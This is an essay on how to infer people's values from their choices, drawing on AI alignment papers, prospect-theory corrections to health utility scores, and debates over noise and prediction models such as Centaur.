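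Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues for the stronger claim that a rational choice maximises expected goodness rather than utility, understood as a measure of the agent's preferences. One advantage is that this would explain why rational preferences are transitive, which choice-first theorists usually take as an axiom. Amounts of expected goodness, like Herb's expected returns, can't form a cycle. Defining preferring something as expecting more money from it would also rule out cycles, but as Wedgwood says, that would be a silly definition, because sensible people buy insurance for more than its expected payout. Goodness is a more promising quantity than money, but the explanation works only if all goods can be measured on one scale.

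### Thick concepts

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that they can. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, since a slightly higher salary abroad wouldn't make her prefer to move. No utility function can represent her preferences, just as none could represent those of the woman with no ranking between writing and law.

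Their main objection to treating preferences as values is that "preference" is a thin concept, which on any reading leaves out why the person ranks things as she does. Without knowing her reasons, we are unlikely to extend her preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. The reasons usually involve thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe and evaluate. Applying a thick concept can take work. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we have to estimate what the other person was trying to do and then decide whether the action made it easier.

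Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling decisions in three stages. In the first, a separate procedure for each concept evaluates the options. Maya might rate her evenings for how restful they are and for how kind they are to her sister. The second stage combines these ratings into a ranking where she is willing to trade one off against the other, and leaves gaps where she isn't. In the third, she chooses using this incomplete ranking. A computer could learn the concepts partly from language models, which have learned from human writing how people use words like "kind". This approach is richer than a list of properties, and it allows for hard choices. But it is a proposal for future research, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't test whether it predicts people's decisions better than simpler models do.

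Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, go further by restricting what can count as a value. They want AI systems, and the companies, markets and governments around them, to serve what people care about, and they don't think rankings or plain written principles can do this. Suppose a chatbot is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The word "helpful" alone doesn't settle whether it should give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

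Their alternative is a family of "thick models of value". They compare these models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. Under one of their rules, a value must be a criterion that people use in choosing and that isn't merely a means to something else, so getting rich doesn't qualify. Under another, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect might explain when to put honesty before tact.

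### Choosing the questions

Edelman and colleagues also argue that we can't ask people about their preferences without a theory of value. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible options and 550 billion pairs to compare. No one could answer questions about more than a tiny fraction of these pairs, so someone has to choose which questions to ask. To find out whether a person values integrity, we might ask whether she would tell the truth when a lie would be kinder, or keep a promise under pressure. We would think of these questions only if we already knew what integrity was.

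This is a good argument for the modest form of the values-first method. Choosing pairs at random would waste most of the questions on differences nobody cares about. A program could choose each question to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, but it would first need a list of hypotheses.

Edelman and colleagues conclude that the choice of questions builds in assumptions about what is *worth* caring about, but this doesn't follow. A pollster can ask about family honour because some people care about it, even if she thinks they shouldn't. Her list of questions doesn't have to be right at the start, because she can ask people to explain their answers and add what she missed.

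The list can still distort what she finds. If every question sets truth against kindness, a man who tells the truth only because he blushes when he lies will appear to have integrity. She could discover his reason by asking whether he would lie in a letter, where no one would see him blush, but only if she had already thought of that explanation.

Judgements about values can depend a lot on who makes them. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent didn't define or describe values, and that 82 per cent used preferences in their place. Two of the researchers annotated each paper using a shared list of questions. They agreed in 86 per cent of cases on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles, but in only 53 per cent on whether its conception of values was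 thin or thick, even though they were reading the same text and had helped to write the questions. An interviewer would probably find it at least as hard to decide whether a stranger's answer expresses a thick value.

The figure of 82 per cent also partly reflects how Smart and colleagues chose their sample. Every paper in it cites at least one of four influential papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Papers on other approaches to alignment would probably rely on preferences less often. The choice of sample is a weaker explanation for the finding that most papers leave values undefined, since researchers who use preferences could still say what they take values to be.

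### When people disagree about the good

A model that includes people's reasons can show more about a disagreement than their rankings alone. One person may rank free speech above content moderation because open argument helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation first to protect people's dignity. Once they know each other's reasons, they might find that both would allow harsh criticism of a politician's record and remove invented stories about her family.

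Where the reasons conflict, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest agreeing on standards for particular roles. People who disagree about whether gambling wastes a life can still agree that an assistant should not lie to its user about the odds. They don't have to settle what is good, but somebody has to decide who takes part in the agreement. In Smart and colleagues' study, 91 per cent of the papers didn't refer to any specific group of people whose values an AI system should follow.

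Edelman and colleagues offer one substantial piece of evidence that thick models can handle disagreement. It comes from Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that one of them, Oliver Klingefjord, developed with others. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant might first say that ChatGPT should tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. The interviewer then asks what he would pay attention to in choosing a response, and he may settle on something like whether the girl can talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one such value to another would become wiser, and the method combines these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest.

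In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging, because people are unlikely to accept the results of a method they find unfair. But people can approve of a process that misdescribes them, and the figure doesn't show that the values the process records predict what they would choose or lead to better advice. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and few exist.

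The same example shows how a rule about form can affect content. The method filters out slogans and ideological positions, which Edelman and colleagues take to include "follow Biblical teachings". That may well be a slogan for some participants, but a devout man may mean exactly what he says and believe that scripture settles the question, whatever a mentor might think. If the interviewer turns his answer into a concern for the girl's opportunities to reflect, it replaces his value with one that his secular neighbours find easier to accept.

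This is a form of paternalism, even though nobody has told him what to value. Maya could face a milder version. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love and community from addictions and passing tastes. A system built this way might treat her evenings on the phone as an addiction or a passing taste without asking who was writing to her. If it did ask, it could learn about her sister, which a record of her choices would not have shown.

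The designers could keep the devout man's original answer next to the revised one and let him choose between them. That would be fairer to him, but it would also let in the slogans the method was meant to filter out. An interviewer could tell his conviction from a slogan only by finding out what he does when following scripture requires him to give something up, or when his friends disagree with it.

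## What if the model that fits best is not the one we would endorse?

Watching what the devout man gives up for scripture would help us predict his choices. But even a perfect prediction would not settle whether an adviser should respect his devotion or question it. Decision theorists distinguish three uses of their theory that bear on this question. The descriptive use is to predict and explain people's choices, the normative use is to specify how an ideally rational agent would choose, and the prescriptive use is to help real people, who get tired and confused, choose better.

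Prescriptive advice can include steps that are in neither descriptive nor normative models. Suppose a woman can't decide between two flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work. An adviser might invent a third flat, with the rent of one and the size of the other, and ask her to compare it with each. Few people would do this unprompted, and no axiom requires it, but it may help her decide.

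More often, an adviser starts with a normative theory and asks questions to estimate the quantities in it. To recommend the treatment with the highest expected utility, a doctor needs the patient's utilities, and finds them by asking the patient to choose between imaginary treatments. The answers come from the patient's actual psychology, so if that differs from an ideally rational agent's, the doctor may infer the wrong utilities.

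### Scoring a life with arthritis

The standard gamble is a common way to measure how bad an illness is. A patient compares living with arthritis for the rest of her life with a gamble that gives her full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills her within a week. The interviewer varies *p* until the patient finds the two equally good. Suppose that happens at *p* = 0.90. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, expected utility theory gives arthritis a utility of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90.

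Health economists multiply such scores by years of life to compare treatments. With a score of 0.90 for arthritis, curing someone who would otherwise have it for ten years is worth 10 × (1 − 0.90) = 1 year of full health.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, argue that this score is probably too high. They rely on prospect theory, the leading descriptive theory of choice under risk. On this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than equally large gains. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed the weighting function

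*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. They also estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, a number usually written λ. A 90 per cent chance of a gain then gets a weight of 0.71, and a 10 per cent chance of a loss gets 0.17.

To correct the patient's score, we need to know what she regards as a gain. Bleichrodt and his co-authors think she will take arthritis as her reference point, because it stays fixed while the interviewer changes the gamble. If *U* is the utility of arthritis, full health is then a gain of 1 − *U* and death a loss of *U*. She is indifferent when

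0.71 × (1 − *U*) = 2.25 × 0.17 × *U*,

which gives *U* = 0.65. If she instead takes death as her reference point, everything is a gain, loss aversion plays no part, and *U* is just 0.71. If she compares everything with full health, the outcomes are all losses, λ cancels out, and *U* is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83.

| How we read her answer | Utility of arthritis | Value of curing ten years of it, in years of full health |
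|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Prospect theory, compared with full health | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| Prospect theory, compared with death | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| Prospect theory, compared with arthritis | 0.65 | 3.5 |

The patient has given one answer, but the cure is worth more than three times as much on one reading as on another.

### Is the correction any good?

We can test the correction by measuring the same utility with two methods. One fixes the certain outcome and varies the probability in the gamble. The other fixes the gamble and asks how many years of life for certain would be as good. Expected utility theory implies that both methods should give the same utilities, but they don't. In an experiment, Bleichrodt and his co-authors found that their correction removed the difference.

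In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) compared five methods on 65 economics students. Prospect theory fitted the answers best overall, but it improved on expected utility only when one option was certain. When both options were gambles, they found no violations of either theory. Asking about pairs of gambles might therefore avoid much of the distortion without any correction.

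Two methods can agree without either being accurate. In *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004) asked healthy volunteers about six arthritic conditions. They used the standard gamble and the time trade-off, in which people judge how many years of full health would be as good as the rest of their life with the condition. The two methods agreed best when the correction treated every outcome of the gamble as a gain. But van Osch and colleagues still favoured the larger correction, which took arthritis as the reference point, because they thought the time trade-off itself gave values that were too high, since people are reluctant to give up years of life. Their argument is sensible, but it rests on a theory of where the biases come from, and they could not measure the size of this one.

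The borrowed values of γ and λ may also be wrong for a particular patient. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured them for each of 97 students. The median γ was 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses, which is much milder probability weighting than Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply. The median λ was 2. With these medians, our patient's 0.90 becomes about 0.77 instead of 0.65. Twenty-seven students showed no loss aversion.

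Lipman and colleagues used each student's own measurements to correct the scores from both methods, which brought them close together. For the mildest condition, the average scores were 0.75 with the standard gamble and 0.67 with the time trade-off before correction, and 0.51 and 0.49 after. But the official Dutch value for the same condition, based on a national sample, is 0.88. It's hard to believe that a mild illness makes life only half as good as full health, and Lipman and colleagues say that such low values need more research.

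### From measuring to advising

None of this requires us to say that the patient made a mistake. We are correcting a measurement, as we would subtract 200 grams from the reading of a kitchen scale that always adds that much. Lipman and colleagues explicitly decline to call loss aversion irrational. Bleichrodt and colleagues (2005) point out that measuring utilities is a descriptive task, so even someone who thinks expected utility is the right theory of rational choice shouldn't use it to interpret people's answers. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008) warn that an adviser who does so may recommend things that are not in a person's best interests.

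The doctor makes the normative assumption when using the corrected utility to give advice. Suppose the patient could have an operation with an 80 per cent chance of full health and a 20 per cent chance of death, giving it an expected utility of 0.80. The doctor would advise against the operation using the uncorrected score of 0.90 for arthritis, but recommend it using the corrected score of 0.65. Yet the patient has just told the interviewer that she would need a 90 per cent chance of success, so the doctor would be recommending an operation she has, in effect, already turned down.

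This happens because the doctor uses the patient's probability weights to interpret her answer and then leaves them out of the advice. To justify that, the doctor has to treat the weights as errors, and purified preferences depend on the same assumption. But the patient, like the people who face the Allais paradox, may know exactly what 90 per cent means and still care more about a small chance of dying than expected utility theory allows. Buchak has defended a theory on which a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

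A hospital manager might reply that if a thousand patients have the operation, about 800 will recover and 200 will die, however the patients weight the probabilities. That is a good reason for the manager to plan with the real probabilities, but not to operate on a thousand people who would each rather keep their arthritis. To overrule them, we would have to hold that people ought to treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires, which is a claim about how to respond to risk rather than about how much health is worth.

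Bleichrodt and his co-authors recommend corrected utilities only when the adviser can't discuss the inconsistencies with the person. A doctor whose patient is awake can instead show her the inconsistencies and ask what she wants to do about them.

### The same forecasts and opposite advice

The economist Glenn Harrison and the philosopher Don Ross treat probability weights differently. They estimate a person's attitude to risk from one set of choices and select the model that describes her best. They then use that model to judge whether her other decisions were good. If the model includes probability weights, they keep them when making that judgement. They defend this by appealing to Dennett's intentional stance, since on their view a person's preferences are whatever best makes sense of how she behaves.

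Suppose Nadia has $20 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $15. She can insure against the loss for $2. From her earlier choices between lotteries, we estimate that each extra dollar is worth the same to her, but that she gives a 90 per cent chance of the better outcome a weight of only 0.71. The remaining 0.29 goes to the worse outcome. To Nadia, being uninsured is as good as having

0.71 × $20 + 0.29 × $5 = $15.65

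for certain. With insurance she has $18, so on Harrison and Ross's approach the policy makes her $2.35 better off. If we treat the weights as an error and use the real probabilities, being uninsured is worth 0.90 × $20 + 0.10 × $5 = $18.50, and the policy makes her 50 cents worse off.

Both advisers use the same model of Nadia and make the same forecast of what she will buy. They disagree only about whether she should buy it, so a better forecast could not settle their disagreement.

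Harrison and Jia Min Ng applied this approach in a laboratory in 2016. They estimated people's attitudes to risk from choices between lotteries, then offered them insurance with known odds. Many of the decisions to buy or refuse insurance left people worse off by the standard of their own estimated preferences. The number of people who bought insurance was therefore a poor guide to how much good it did them.

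It also shows that Harrison and Ross don't defer to every choice. If Nadia turned the policy down, they would say she had lost $2.35, because they trust her lottery choices more than her insurance decision. Someone else could trust the insurance decision and discount the lottery choices because the lotteries were unfamiliar. Harrison and Ross can plausibly reply that simple lotteries are easier to understand. That would be a reason to give the lottery choices more authority, but it doesn't come from how well a model fits them.

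Their method has the advantage of using Nadia's own attitudes instead of an average. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, complain that many researchers assume parameter values for prospect theory from earlier studies. In their own experiments, in which students could lose real money, a majority behaved as if they considered what they would have at the end, even when an outcome was described as a loss. If our arthritis patient thought like this, a correction for loss aversion would lower her score for no reason.

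### Noise or preference?

To estimate Nadia's preferences, we also have to decide which of her choices to attribute to chance. People often answer differently when asked the same question twice, so every model of choice needs some account of noise, and that account can change what people seem to prefer.

Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have found that people seem more cautious when they choose between two gambles than when they put a price on each. In a typical experiment, someone chooses a high chance of a moderate prize over a low chance of a large one, but puts a higher price on the riskier gamble. Some researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences about risk and form them as they answer. Others concluded that at least one of the two methods is biased.

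*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same pattern can arise when preferences are stable. Suppose everyone in a group values a 50 per cent chance of $30 at exactly $15, so they would all rather have the gamble than $14 for certain. Their answers are noisy and follow a bell curve around $15. The standard deviation is $1 when they state a price, so about 16 per cent name a price below $14. It rises to $2 when they choose between the gamble and $14, so about 31 per cent take the $14. An observer who ignored the noise would say that choosing makes people more cautious, although nobody's preferences have changed.

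If everyone valued the gamble at $13 instead, the same noise would make them look less cautious when choosing than when naming a price. About 69 per cent would take the $14, while 84 per cent would name a price below $14. More noise pushes the proportions towards a half, whichever option people really prefer.

O'Donoghue and colleagues then tested whether each result from 323 earlier experiments was compatible with stable preferences, under various assumptions about the noise. Even under their strictest assumptions for this test, they could reject stable preferences in only about 20 per cent of the experiments. This finding depends on allowing choices and prices to be noisy to different degrees. If both had identical noise, any real difference between the two proportions would be evidence against stable preferences. If the noise only had to average zero and could take any shape, every pair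 of proportions would be compatible with stable preferences, so no experiment of this kind could count against them.

The old conclusion about instability may still be partly right. Another set of experiments recorded choices and stated prices from the same people. When O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that both the noise and the differences between people followed bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. But the direction of the effect was inconsistent, with choosing making people more cautious in about half the groups and stating prices doing so in the other half. They point out that a rejection could also mean the assumptions about noise were wrong.

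These assumptions are mostly about psychology, and we can test some of them by asking people the same question many times. But when we call a deviation noise, we also decide that an adviser may ignore it. That seems fair when Nadia takes the $14 on Monday and the gamble on Tuesday and can't say why, but less fair if she takes the $14 whenever her rent is due.

### Prediction with no stated values

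If the goal were only to fit behaviour, we wouldn't need a utility function at all. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they had fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in gambling, memory, learning and many other tasks.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of the training. It predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison. On average, it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, while the specialised models gave it about 57 per cent. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the structure of the task itself.

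Critics doubted that this made Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat back up to 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same answer. Someone who understood the order would have obeyed it, but Centaur often kept predicting the answers people had given under the original instructions. It seems to have relied partly on statistical patterns in the answers, so its forecasts may be unreliable where those patterns change.

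Even a version of Centaur without these faults would fall short for our purposes. Trained on enough of Maya's evenings, it might predict exactly when she picks up her phone, and also that she would say at breakfast that she prefers to read. But these forecasts would not show which of the two reflects her preference and which is a lapse.

Such a model can still help us explain Maya's choices. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule predicted badly. In these cases, people's choices followed a pattern that the rule had missed. They revised the rule to cover this pattern, and the new rule was easy to understand and predicted about as well as Centaur. A similar search might show that Maya's choices have something to do with her sister.

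### Bits for and bits against

Charlie Steiner, who objected to Worley's agenda, starts a theory of what people value in the series of posts "Reducing Goodhart" from the idea that we attribute values to people because doing so helps us predict them. A value is like the ideal gas law, which is useful within limits but isn't part of the basic description of the world. We can say that a man prefers two bananas to one without having a complete theory of him. The claim is good if it predicts what he does in many situations, and bad if his answer changes with the wording of the question. It can be good even if he has never had two bananas, because it may explain how he has reacted to getting one.

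Steiner suggests scoring a model of a person by the number of bits it saves in predicting her, minus the number of bits needed to describe it. Suppose that in a 30-day month Maya spends 24 evenings on her phone and 6 with a book. Someone with no idea what she will do needs 1 bit per evening to record her choices, or 30 in all. With a model that gives the phone an 80 per cent chance each evening, recording them takes about 22 bits, which saves 8. If the model takes 4 bits to describe, it scores 4. Now suppose her sister was free to write on exactly those 24 evenings. A model on which Maya wants to hear from her sister predicts every choice and saves all 30 bits. Even if it takes 12 bits to describe, it scores 18.

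But the phone also buzzed on those 24 evenings, because her sister's messages make it buzz. A model in which Maya wants to read but can't ignore a buzzing phone also saves 30 bits, and if it is equally long, it also scores 18. We could try to separate the two models by silencing the phone. If Maya still checks it when her sister is free, the model with the sister predicts better. Steiner wants a value to predict well across a wide range of situations, so this test should count.

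Some ties will remain, as the theorem about planners and rewards would lead us to expect. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner says that several models can all be acceptable descriptions of the same person, and rejects the common view that one of the tied models describes Maya's true values and we don't know which. To choose between the models, Steiner would look at how people want to be modelled. Most people, for example, want an observer to treat an addiction as something that gets in the way of what they value. Steiner accepts that this is circular, since we need a model of people to find out how they want to be modelled.

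Steiner wants to build AI systems that learn what people want. On this view, such a system doesn't have to find a single correct model of people, but it does have to avoid pushing the world into strange conditions where the acceptable models diverge, or where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner told a commenter that a trustworthy system would look at such conditions and then stay away from them. The commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies.

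Before applying the scoring rule, we also have to restrict the candidates to models that describe Maya as an agent, because Centaur might save more bits than any model that mentions values. Steiner acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how to define that set. The score can't measure how important a value is, since Maya may be very consistent about which mug she uses while still working out what she owes her sister.

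### When should a better fit change our minds?

How people want to be modelled can't be the only test of a model, because some people want to be flattered. A man may want others to see him as generous. If he gives nothing when he is rich, when he is poor or when nobody is looking, the model he would endorse wrongly predicts that he will give. Its poor fit is a reason to doubt that he is generous, though he may sincerely wish he were. We can't tell from the fit whether he should give more.

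An adviser should also change their mind when a better model shows that a choice came from a false belief. Suppose Nadia buys insurance because she thinks that one person in three suffers the loss. A model that includes her beliefs will predict her choices better than one that gives her an unusual dread of losses. For instance, it will predict that she stops buying once she learns the real odds. Her adviser then has a reason to tell her the odds, and this requires no assumptions beyond those of Bernheim's criterion for mistakes.

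If she already knows the odds, the adviser could tell her that a hundred such policies would cost her $200 and save her, on average, $150. She might say she had never thought of it like that and cancel the policy. Or she might say that $50 is a fair price for not worrying. In that case, she was paying partly to avoid worry, and an adviser who left that out had described her options badly. Either answer would help the two advisers agree, because Nadia would have told them how to treat the weight they both found in her choices.

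The doctor can't ask the unconscious patient whether she wants the operation on her arthritis, which has an 80 per cent chance of success. The doctor has an old questionnaire and an estimate of her probability weights that fits it. A better estimate would help the doctor predict what she would say if she woke up. If the doctor thinks her own attitude to risk should decide the matter, the doctor should follow the prediction that she would refuse, and not operate. If the doctor thinks she would be wrong to refuse, predicting her refusal more accurately won't change the advice.
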